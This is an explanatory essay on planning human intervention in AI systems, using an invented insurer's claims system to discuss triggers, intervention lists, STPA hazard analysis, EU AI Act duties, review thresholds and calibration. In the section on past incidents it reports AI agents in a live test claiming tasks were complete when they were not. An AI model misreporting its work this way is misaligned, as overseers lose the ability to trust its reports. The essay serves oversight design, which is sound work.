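# Designing AI systems for the point at which human intervention becomes necessary

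## What it means to plan for human intervention

Planning for human intervention means deciding, before anyone relies on an AI system, when a person must make a decision or take over, who that person is, and what happens if nobody responds. Many AI systems handle nearly all cases correctly, and their designers know fairly well where problems remain. These may involve documents unlike anything in the training data, or events that change what an ordinary case looks like. A system's operating limits are the conditions for which its designers built and tested it. The system may run for weeks without help within these limits, but someone with the authority and information to act must be ready when it gets close to them.

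The running example is an invented insurer whose system decides 10,000 claims a day, mostly for damage such as cracked windscreens and burst pipes, and gets nearly all of them right. The designers know that the system is less reliable after a storm, when claims arrive in unusual numbers and describe unusual damage, and for some weeks after the insurer rewrites a policy, when it tends to apply the old wording. An uncorrected error costs €200. A review by a claims handler costs €5 and takes 6 minutes. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the decisions they review, and they never overturn a correct decision.

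These figures don't come from a real insurer, and they are simplified. They put the same price on every error, although a wrongful refusal that leaves a family without heating in January is worse than a small overpayment. Real reviewers also change some correct decisions to wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that human overseers can themselves introduce inaccuracies and biases. The example leaves this out, which makes review look somewhat better than it is.

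### Intervention points

An intervention point is a situation, known in advance, in which a person must decide or take over even if the system is working as designed. Suppose a storm brings an insurer 900 roof claims in one day. The insurer's AI system processes them as intended, but its builders know that it estimates storm damage poorly, so a person should decide these claims.

A malfunction differs from the storm because something breaks. For example, a database connection drops, or a software update makes the system refuse every claim from one postcode. A sensible plan provides for the malfunctions that designers can foresee, but a plan that relies on error messages and crashes will miss the storm, when the system has not malfunctioned. Gaube and colleagues allow for both situations, describing people taking over either when the system fails or when it reaches the boundary of its competence.

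Requiring human approval of every claim would cover the storm, but the insurer would need 10,000 six-minute reviews a day. That is 1,000 hours of work, enough to occupy 125 people on eight-hour shifts without a break, and it would cost €50,000 a day. At €200 per error, the reviewers would have to correct 250 errors a day to recover that cost, and they would still miss three in ten errors. Most of their time would go to windscreen and pipe claims that the system had already handled correctly. An intervention point directs the same attention to cases where there is a reason to expect trouble.

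Audit differs from both because it happens after decisions have been issued. Someone who samples last month's decisions and finds that the system underpaid storm claims can correct next month's decisions and perhaps reopen old files, but the claimants have already received their letters. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch behaviour across many tasks and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Intervention points belong to real-time oversight, but they depend on the slower kinds, since the insurer probably learned about its storm problem when somebody reviewed a bad month's decisions.

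To act on an intervention point, the system needs a measurable condition, called a trigger. For the storm, the trigger might be more than 50 roof claims from one district in a day. When the trigger fires, the system sends the case or the action to a person, which is called escalation. A handover goes further by transferring control, along with the information the person needs to use it. The fallback is whatever replaces the system if it stops or someone stops it, such as a simpler program, a manual process or a safe halt.

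The designers record these arrangements in an intervention list, which gives each point's trigger, the person responsible, the time allowed and the default if nobody answers. The storm entry might name the head of property claims and give her four hours to respond. If she does not, roof claims from the district stay unpaid and each claimant receives a message explaining the delay. Waiting also does harm, especially to people with holes in their roofs, so the insurer may prefer a different default, such as a small advance payment. It should always set some default, because otherwise the outcome depends on whatever the software does with an unanswered request.

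### Reactive and anticipatory oversight

A person can oversee an AI system while it runs or before it starts. In reactive oversight, the person watches the system and corrects it. For example, a claims handler follows decisions on a screen and stops the ones that look wrong. In anticipatory oversight, the person decides in advance when the system may act and when it must stop and ask. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools.

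Both forms fit into a scheme that engineers worked out long before current AI. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what happens to the human operator when a computer takes over direct control of a power plant, an aircraft or an undersea vehicle. The operator becomes a supervisor, much like a manager who gives staff general directions and receives summaries in return. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions.

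The supervisor first plans what the computer should do and when it should shut down. At the insurer, managers settle at this stage which claims the system may decide alone. Someone then teaches the computer ("instructing" in the 1984 report) by turning the plan into rules and settings it can follow, including triggers. Once the system runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes minor adjustments. The supervisor intervenes by interrupting the automatic process, either to stop one task and start another or to handle an emergency by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened in order to plan better.

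These functions repeat at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the small adjustments of monitoring happen in a fast inner loop, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons from experience reach the plan more slowly still. For the insurer, the intervals might be minutes, days and months. A storm can end before the slowest loop changes anything, which is a good reason to do some of the thinking before the storm season.

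Reactive oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Anticipatory oversight consists mainly of planning and teaching, and it improves through learning. The trigger connects the two because someone writes it during planning and it prompts an intervention while the system runs.

Neither form is enough without the other. Watching alone fails when there is too much to watch. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and concluded that the system should ideally alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. At the insurer, 10,000 claims a day means about one every nine seconds around the clock, while a single review takes six minutes.

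Planning alone fails because no plan covers everything. According to the 1984 report, the human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could state the criteria for good control in numbers. That comparison is more than forty years old and is of little use for judging present systems, but the reason behind it has held up better. A set of triggers can contain only what somebody thought of and managed to express, so a person still has to watch for problems the triggers miss. The insurer's next bad month, for example, may come from something other than storms or new policy wording.

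When a safe automatic response exists and delay would be harmful, it can be better to let the machine act at the moment of greatest danger and bring in a person afterward. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the main safety systems in an extreme abnormality, while human operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves.

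Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer must both understand when action is needed and have the means to carry it out; someone named as overseer without the means is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. A claims handler who spots the storm problem on Monday afternoon but has no power to hold payments is in that position. That power should be granted during planning, because someone more senior than the handler usually has to approve it.

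### Anticipatory governance

The term "anticipatory" has a separate history in public policy, where anticipatory governance means preparing rules, capacities and institutions for plausible futures before they arrive, and revising them as evidence comes in. Scholars of science and technology developed the idea around nanotechnology, on which the United States had launched a large national research programme while its uses and risks were still unclear. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) organised the idea around foresight (thinking through possible futures), engagement (involving the public) and integration (bringing both into the scientists' own work).

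David Guston, a co-author of that chapter, later defended the idea more fully in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He describes it as a capacity, spread widely through society, for managing new technologies "while such management is still possible". Critics had objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern and that the public knew almost nothing about it. They also suspected that scholars who worked so closely with scientists would come to share the scientists' overconfidence. Guston claims only that the approach, though perhaps not a complete solution, lets people who previously had no say offer visions of the future. The objection about indistinctness is weaker for a claims system, whose designers can describe its task and likely errors in some detail, than for a general-purpose AI agent, whose uses nobody can fully list beforehand.

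In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on policy, published its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies each of them to AI. The values are those of the 2019 OECD AI Principles. Strategic intelligence means collecting early signs of trouble, for example through a public monitor of AI incidents, and studying possible futures. Stakeholder engagement ranges from informing people to developing policy with them. Agile regulation includes sandboxes, in which firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. International co-operation is meant to keep countries'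 rules compatible.

The framework is written for governments. Perset and colleagues extend its audience to "other innovation actors and societies", but almost all the tools they describe are policy tools, and none is an engineering method. The framework gives an insurer no procedure for choosing a trigger or working out how many reviewers to employ on a Monday after a storm. The insurer can, however, use the material that such policies produce. OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* recommends tracking incidents to reveal patterns of risk, and a designer who searches those records may find intervention points that other organisations discovered only after harm had occurred.

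### The duties in European law

In the European Union, some of this planning is becoming a legal duty for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, Article 12 requires that a high-risk system allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems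 that fall under the EU product legislation listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For example, a private firm that puts an Annex III system into service in November 2027 and leaves its design alone can keep using it without meeting either requirement. The claims example does not assume that the insurer's system is or isn't high-risk, and the insurer has reasons to plan either way.

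## Finding the intervention points before deployment

People can only find the intervention points they know to look for, so the first decision is who takes part. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined chatbot for US veterans waiting to see a counsellor. If transgender veterans and social scientists join the planning, the group is more likely to notice that the chatbot handles sensitive topics badly. The group may also ask whether an emergency should lead to a call to the police or to support that the veteran has chosen. The insurer would want a claims handler who worked through the last storm, someone from the complaints department, a lawyer and a few policyholders.

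### From operating limits to hazards

The group starts by writing down the operating limits in terms that a program or a person can check. The insurer might write that it tested the system on home and car claims below €5,000, under the policy wording in force in January, in districts with no more than 50 roof claims a day. The last limit replaces "normal weather", which is too vague to check. Each limit gives an intervention point. For example, a claim for €8,000 should go to a person because nobody knows how well the system decides claims that large.

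A hazard analysis then looks for ways the system could do harm even inside its limits. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effects. This would find the dropped database connection but could easily miss the storm, in which every component works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits the purpose better because it treats safety as a control problem. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn analysts not to assume that a system's specified functions are safe and correct. They give the example of an aircraft that flies into the ground while under control, a hazard that a search for technical failures may miss.

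In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses they want to prevent. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, notes that these can include fairness, assets and reputation. The method therefore also works for a claims office. The insurer's losses might be that a claimant goes without a repair the policy covers, that the insurer pays money it does not owe, and that it treats people with the same damage differently.

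The analysts derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Here, the hazard is that the claims operation underpays valid claims. The storm is the worst outside condition rather than a hazard, because the insurer cannot prevent it. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against using the word "unsafe" in any of them because it leaves the actual condition unstated.

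In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The claims system controls payments, handlers can overrule the system, and the head of property claims can put a whole class of claims on hold. Managers can rewrite a policy, which changes the rules everyone else applies. Complaints, reopened files and daily totals serve as feedback. Thomas (2013) explains in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that each controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the situation, and that accidents often occur when that model is wrong. The insurer's system has a wrong model when it applies the old wording after a policy rewrite.

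The third step is to find control actions that would lead to a hazard. Thomas distinguishes four types, which the table applies to the insurer.

| Type of control action | Example at the insurer | Intervention point |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The system does not send roof claims to a person after a storm | A surge in roof claims |
| Someone or something takes a harmful action | The system refuses a claim under a clause that no longer applies | A claim under new wording |
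| The action comes too early or too late | The system makes a final payment for a leak before the wall has dried and the full damage is visible | An early final payment for water damage |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The head of property claims lifts a storm hold while damaged roofs are still coming in | The end of a hold |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a complete entry as one that includes the controller, the action, the type, the context and the link to a hazard. The context is the most useful part for an intervention list, because a context such as "after a storm" becomes a trigger once somebody finds a way to measure it.

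The fourth step is to work out how each harmful action could happen. The insurer might count roof claims by the policyholder's postal address, so that a landlord's 12 damaged houses count towards a district the storm never reached. The alert might go to an inbox that nobody opens on Sundays. The head of property claims might order a hold in time, but the payment software might not apply it because the night's payments are already in the queue.

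Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators used for storyboarding. They found that the steps carry over to AI but need adapting where models are opaque or their outputs complex. The work takes time; for the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. Case studies like these, in which the analysts document their own experience, show that people can use STPA on AI systems, but not how many hazards it misses.

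A team with less time may want a language model to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several new hazards, including model calls that leave no record, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results. A person who knows the claims process should therefore check whatever the tool produces.

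### Scenarios, silent running and past incidents

Scenarios let the insurer test the expectations in its hazard analysis. It can replay the claims from its last big storm at the rate they originally arrived, then repeat the exercise with new policy wording in the same week. The test should include the people as well as the software. If 900 roof claims arrive, the head of property claims can decide within four hours whether to hold them, but reviewing them all would take 90 hours.

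Analysts can also structure scenarios so that gaps are easier to see, which is one aim of the formal approach in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025). Finding gaps this way still depends on the diagram the analysts work from. If they left out the repair firms that send in cost estimates, they are unlikely to notice that scenarios about wrong estimates are missing.

Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by how it carried out and documented this exercise, and by whether it acted on the results. The accuracy of its predictions is a poor measure because, as they point out, a team may foresee a harm and then prevent it, so a successful exercise can produce a wrong forecast.

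Next, the insurer runs the system silently on real claims. Handlers still make the decisions that take effect, and nobody outside the project sees the system's output. If the system and the handlers disagree on 300 claims in a day, a senior handler who does not know which decisions came from the system can settle them in about 30 hours. Disagreements that cluster around one clause or one type of damage suggest an intervention point. The senior handler should also check some claims on which the system and the handlers agree, because both can make the same mistake.

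A silent run tests the system only under the conditions that occur during it. If a severe storm strikes once a year on average and is equally likely in any week, a four-week run has only about a 7% chance of including one. A silent run also can't show how claimants will respond to the system's letters, because they never receive any.

Past incidents fill some of these gaps. The insurer can search its reopened files and upheld complaints for conditions that someone could have measured before the harm occurred. It can also learn from incidents elsewhere. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which some AI agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it was not. In response, the insurer might add a trigger for any claim that its system marks as paid when the bank has no record of the payment.

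### Six kinds of intervention point

Sorting intervention points by type helps reveal missing ones, because different types need different triggers. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues list triggers based on uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift over many actions. Two other types come from outside the system's behaviour: decisions the law reserves for a person and decisions the affected person contests.

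Cases outside the operating limits are easy to detect when the limit concerns something on the claim form, such as the amount. A claim from a storm victim who reports a stained ceiling as a burst pipe is harder to detect, because it looks ordinary and does not add to the count of roof claims. To catch it, the insurer needs information from outside the claim, such as a record of severe weather at that address on that date.

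The usual trigger for uncertain cases is a confidence threshold, which sends a claim to a person when the estimated probability of error is above a set level. This fails when the system makes an error but estimates a low probability of one. After a policy rewrite, for example, the system may still apply the old wording with confidence scores as high as before, so the insurer needs a trigger based on the date of the change.

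Irreversible or costly actions include large payments, but decisions about small sums can also harm people. Refusing a €300 boiler repair in January costs the insurer little, and the claimant can appeal, but her family may spend two weeks in a cold house before anyone corrects the decision. The designers should therefore ask what happens to the person in the meantime, as well as whether the insurer can reverse the decision.

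Some decisions need a person because the law requires one, whatever the system's error rate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The trigger is the type of decision, and a lawyer should define it. The difficult case is an insurer's handler who signs 40 machine-written refusals an hour. That leaves 90 seconds for each, but a proper review takes six minutes, so the insurer should not assume that the signatures count as human decisions.

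A claimant can trigger human intervention by contesting a decision, provided the insurer recognises the objection. She may never file a complaint, and only write in a chat window that her neighbour received money for the same damage. The insurer should therefore treat any clear disagreement as a trigger, whatever its form. This still misses people who give up silently. Baum and colleagues stress that people can contest a decision only if an institution recognises their right to do so and they have the resources to use it.

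A change in the system's surroundings is easiest to handle when it happens on a known date, as a policy rewrite does. Gradual change is harder. If the price of roof repairs rises by 1% a month and the system's estimates stay the same, after a year repairs cost almost 13% more than the system estimates, although no payment looks unusual compared with the previous day's. The insurer can detect this gap by comparing its payments with builders' invoices every month.

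### The intervention list

Four entries from the insurer's list might look like this.

| Intervention point | Trigger | Responsible person | Time allowed | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | More than 50 roof claims from one district in a day | Head of property claims | 4 hours | Roof claims from the district stay unpaid, and each claimant receives a message explaining the delay |
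| New policy wording | Any claim under a clause that changed in the past 6 weeks | Handler on duty for the new wording | 1 working day | The claim stays undecided and moves to the team leader |
| Refusal that leaves a home without heating or water | The system proposes such a refusal | Senior handler on duty | 2 hours | The insurer pays for an emergency repair and leaves the rest of the claim open |
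| Disputed decision | The claimant disagrees, through any channel | A named handler who had no part in the decision | 5 working days | The case moves to the complaints manager, and the insurer stops any attempt to recover money |

The defaults differ because delay is more harmful in some cases than in others. A case under new wording can usually wait a day, but a family without water needs some action even if the senior handler is asleep.

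Each entry names one person responsible for each case. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting oversight, which covers known limitations, signals, decision thresholds, authority and escalation procedures. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other.

The list should also state what the responsible person may do. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) arranges interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require, especially planning. For a system that decides separate cases, the levels are as follows.

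1. The person rejects a decision and lets the system try again later, for instance when new information arrives.
2. The person rejects or changes the decision in the current case.
3. The person changes data, thresholds or rules for that case.
4. The person makes such a change as an experiment, to see its effect.
5. The person changes how the system will decide certain future cases.
6. The person influences several connected cases and watches for side effects.

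A handler who corrects one refusal is intervening at level 2. Holding all new roof claims from a district is a level 5 intervention, and it needs someone who can foresee how the delay will affect claimants and repair firms.

Interventions in Herrmann's sense are temporary, unlike an emergency stop, which shuts the system down completely, or a reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. For example, truck drivers switch off their automatic braking assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars set it off, and sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. The insurer can likewise give every hold an expiry date, and if it keeps needing the same hold, it should change the system. Herrmann derived his levels from a psychological theory of action and did not test them on users, so the order of difficulty remains a hypothesis.

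### The normative agenda and who must answer for it

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight for AI agents. The person in charge, called the principal, writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must turn to a human. Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

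Their example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, most of the requests it declines are from students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. A trigger based on the share of student requests declined would reveal it, but she might not think to write one until she had inspected a week's work and realised what she had not told the agent.

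Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this arrangement can fail. In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable, for example because the principal never wrote that students take priority. In a translation failure, she wrote it, but the software cannot turn it into an instruction the agent can use. In a compliance failure, the agent has a usable instruction but doesn't follow it. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's record with the agenda. The principal must answer for a poor agenda or careless inspection, and the provider for translation and compliance failures. The provider must also answer if the system keeps records that no person could realistically read.

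The most contentious claim, from Baum and colleagues, is that the principal must answer for harm the agent causes even when everyone was careful. Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The principal must still answer for it, by which they mean that the people affected can demand her reasons. She may be able to justify what happened or offer a valid excuse, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither.

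The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against her conduct. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had an earlier opportunity, because her role required her to guard against leaks and she could take precautions when she wrote and revised the agenda. They disagree about whether being able to take precautions against a type of harm is enough to make someone answerable for an unforeseeable instance of it. The reply is persuasive that the principal owes an explanation, since a colleague whose draft has leaked can reasonably ask what she did to prevent it. It does not show that she owes compensation, a question that Baum and colleagues leave open.

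They also limit their account to a single human principal and say it needs further work before it covers institutions. This limit matters for the insurer because the head of property claims can explain why she held a district's claims, but she may have had no say in how many reviewers the company employed.

### Points that nobody listed

Nobody can list every intervention point, and a neat list may wrongly convince managers and regulators that somebody is in control. Baum and colleagues want the principal to write down what she can, with her reasons, and to revise it as inspection reveals omissions, but they do not require a complete agenda. They acknowledge that an organisation could do all this to satisfy a regulator without changing anything. They think written reasons, readable records and a principal who is accountable regardless of the paperwork make such a pretence easier to identify,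 but do not prevent it.

This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on inspection, which may find a missing entry only after the omission has harmed someone. Catch-all triggers can shorten the delay because they respond to signs of trouble, whatever the cause. The insurer might hold refusals of any claim type once they reach twice their usual number, send every unfamiliar type of damage to a person, and let any handler stop a decision that looks wrong. It could also have reviewers check a random 1% of decisions before they go out, which would cost €500 a day.

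Suppose an unlisted problem causes 40 wrong refusals a day. If they all concern one type of claim that normally has 20 refusals a day, the total rises to 60 and the first trigger fires that day. If they are spread thinly across many types, the insurer depends on the random sample to find them. On average, the sample includes one of them every two and a half days, and reviewers catch 70% of those, so they correct one about every three and a half days. By then the system has made about 140 wrong refusals, and a single correction may look like an isolated mistake.

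Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the harm. An insurer can reopen 140 windscreen claims and pay them late, but it cannot undo weeks without heating. Where late correction is not good enough, the insurer can have people make those decisions until it has better triggers. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that organisations should postpone deploying high-risk agents if they cannot yet meet the conditions for effective oversight.

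## Setting a confidence threshold for review

Most triggers on an intervention list are facts a program can look up, such as an amount or a date. For uncertain cases, the trigger is a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error causes, how much time and money a review takes, and how often reviewers improve the decision.

### The cost rule

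In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should use the reject option, which means declining to answer. If declining costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the classifier should decline whenever its probability of error exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. With two possible answers, the classifier then answers only if one has a probability above 80%. At the insurer, a review costs €5 and an error €200, so c = 0.025.

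That figure assumes that the reviewer always gets the claim right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, make the same assumption for AI agents that can pass a decision to a person. The insurer's reviewers catch only 70% of errors, so the expected saving from a review is the error probability times the catch rate times the cost of an error. A review is worthwhile when

p × 0.7 × €200 > €5, which gives p > 3.6%.

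Reviewing a claim is worth the cost if the chance of error is 5% (an expected saving of €7), but not if it is 3% (€4.20).

The example has so far assumed that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Suppose instead that they wrongly change a share w of the correct decisions they see, and that each such change also costs €200. With catch rate r, error cost L and review cost k, the condition becomes

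p × r × L − (1 − p) × w × L > k, or p > (k + wL) / ((r + w)L).

The threshold rises from 3.6% to 6.25% if w is 2%, and to 10% if w is 5%. The effect is large because nearly all the claims near the threshold are correct, so reviewers have many chances to spoil one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a related rule for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one. If the senior agent decides from scratch and is right 95% of the time, the threshold would be 7.5% with the insurer's costs.

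Costs also differ between claims. If the insurer values the harm of wrongly leaving a family without heating at €2,000, the original rule gives a threshold of about 0.36%, which is low enough to justify reviewing every such refusal, as the intervention list already requires. The insurer should also measure the catch rate rather than guess it, because a rate of 35% would double the ordinary threshold to 7.1%.

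### How much to decide automatically

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases in which its confidence is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the cases the system decides alone, but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the system's error estimates are accurate and a day's 10,000 claims fall into four groups: 6,000 with a 0.5% chance of error, 3,000 with 2%, 800 with 5% and 200 with 35%. Without any review, the system would make about 200 errors a day.

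| Claims sent to a person | Decided automatically | Error rate among automatic decisions | Reviews a day | Daily cost of reviews and remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% | 0 | €40,000 |
| 35% chance of error | 98% | 1.3% | 200 | €31,200 |
| 5% or more | 90% | 1.0% | 1,000 | €29,600 |
| 2% or more | 60% | 0.5% | 4,000 | €36,200 |
| All | 0% | – | 10,000 | €62,000 |

The cheapest option is to review claims with at least a 5% chance of error, as the cost rule predicts. Lowering the threshold to 2% halves the error rate, but it takes another 300 hours of review a day and costs €6,600 more than it saves.

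Even the cheapest option leaves 123 errors a day, 90 in automatic decisions and 33 that reviewers missed. If the insurer finds that number unacceptable, it has probably set the cost of an error too low, or it needs a better system.

### Where the reviewer can help

A reviewer may be more likely to catch the system's error on one claim than on another, even when the system is equally likely to be wrong about both. Suppose the system has a 6% chance of error on both a photograph of storm damage and a builder's estimate, each uncaught error costs €200, and a review costs €5. If handlers catch 90% of the errors on photographs and 30% of those on estimates, reviewing the photograph saves €10.80 on average and reviewing the estimate saves €3.60, so only the photograph is worth reviewing.

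Learning to defer builds this difference into the system's training. Developers train a rule on past cases that record the system's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. The rule sends a case to a person when people tend to do better than the system on cases like it, which isn't always when the system is least sure. Training requires human decisions on a broad range of cases, including those the system would normally handle itself. The insurer has these from its silent run. The rule also reflects the strengths of the handlers who supplied the data, so it can become wrong when an experienced storm assessor leaves.

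A simpler method ranks cases by review value, which accounts for the chance of error, how easily a person could correct the error, how much the case matters and the resources a review takes. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which 144 could be reviewed. Both rankings selected almost nothing but wrong answers, but about 102 of those chosen by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk.

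Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed. It never selected answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because these were the hardest to repair. The test involved no human reviewers, and Park and colleagues assigned the ease of repair themselves based on the type of error. An insurer that ranks claims this way should reserve some reviews for errors that are difficult to correct.

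### Calibration and how to measure it

All these calculations need calibrated error probabilities, which means the system should be wrong on about 5% of the claims to which it assigns a 5% chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in these probabilities simply shifts the threshold. If the insurer's system underestimates every error probability by two percentage points, it will refer claims only when the true probability exceeds about 5.6%, even though the threshold is set at 3.6%.

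The usual measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator groups cases by stated confidence, takes the gap between stated and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. This average can be low even when poor calibration in one group is expensive. Suppose that after a policy rewrite the 3,000 claims in the 2% group are wrong 6% of the time, while the other groups stay accurate. The four-point gap affects 30% of claims, so the calibration error is only 0.012. But at a 6% error rate, all 3,000 claims should be reviewed, and leaving them unreviewed costs the insurer €10,200 a day.

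A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless. A model that always states its average accuracy has a calibration error of zero, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The insurer's system could assign a 2% chance of error to every claim and never refer one for review. Evaluators therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

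The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer it in *ConfidenceBench* because expected calibration error changes with how cases are grouped. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't isolate calibration.

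The most useful check on a threshold is the actual error rate among cases close to it, but measuring that rate takes a lot of data. A sample of 1,000 claims with a true error rate of 4% could easily contain anywhere from 28 to 52 errors by chance, so the measured rate could fall on either side of 3.6%. The people who check these claims must also be more thorough than ordinary reviewers. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would find 28 out of 40 and conclude that the rate was 2.8%.

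When the confidence scores are inaccurate, developers can recalibrate them by mapping each score to the error rate observed at that score. The mapping normally keeps the cases in the same order, so it corrects the scores without making the system better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some organisations want a guarantee of accuracy rather than the lowest cost, and *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) observes that existing reject-option methods give no clear guidance on how to get one. Conformal prediction provides a particular kind of guarantee. The insurer takes 999 past claims that were not used to build the system and whose correct outcomes it knows. For each claim, it calculates a score of one minus the probability that the system gave to the correct outcome. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the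 990th as a cutoff. For a new claim, the system lists every outcome (full payment, part payment or refusal) whose score does not exceed the cutoff. If the list contains exactly one outcome, the system decides the claim, and otherwise a person does.

The list will contain the correct outcome with a probability of at least 99%, however poor the underlying model is. A poor model produces longer lists, so people have more work to do. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new claim and the 999 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A storm or new policy wording breaks this assumption at a time when the insurer most needs the guarantee.

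The 99% is also an average over all claims, including those that go to a person. Out of 10,000 lists, about 100 may omit the correct outcome. If the system decides 5,000 claims alone and all 100 omissions are among them, its error rate on those claims is 2%. To limit that rate directly, the insurer can fix a threshold first and then check a random sample of the claims the system would decide alone. If a thorough check of 300 claims finds no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, as long as future claims resemble the sample.

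### Getting an error probability from a language model

The probabilities a language model assigns to the next piece of text are different from the probability that its decision about a claim is correct. Builders can estimate the latter by prompting the model to rate its confidence, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or training a separate estimator on the model's past successes and mistakes.

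Asking a model to state its confidence takes fewer resources than other ways of estimating it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, uses a prompt containing the question, the model's own answer and a request for a confidence number from 0 to 100. The quality of that number varies widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367.

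Models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) collected 102 answers per model on a chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% and got 84% right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right. The same threshold would therefore send too few of Gemini's answers to review and too many of Claude's.

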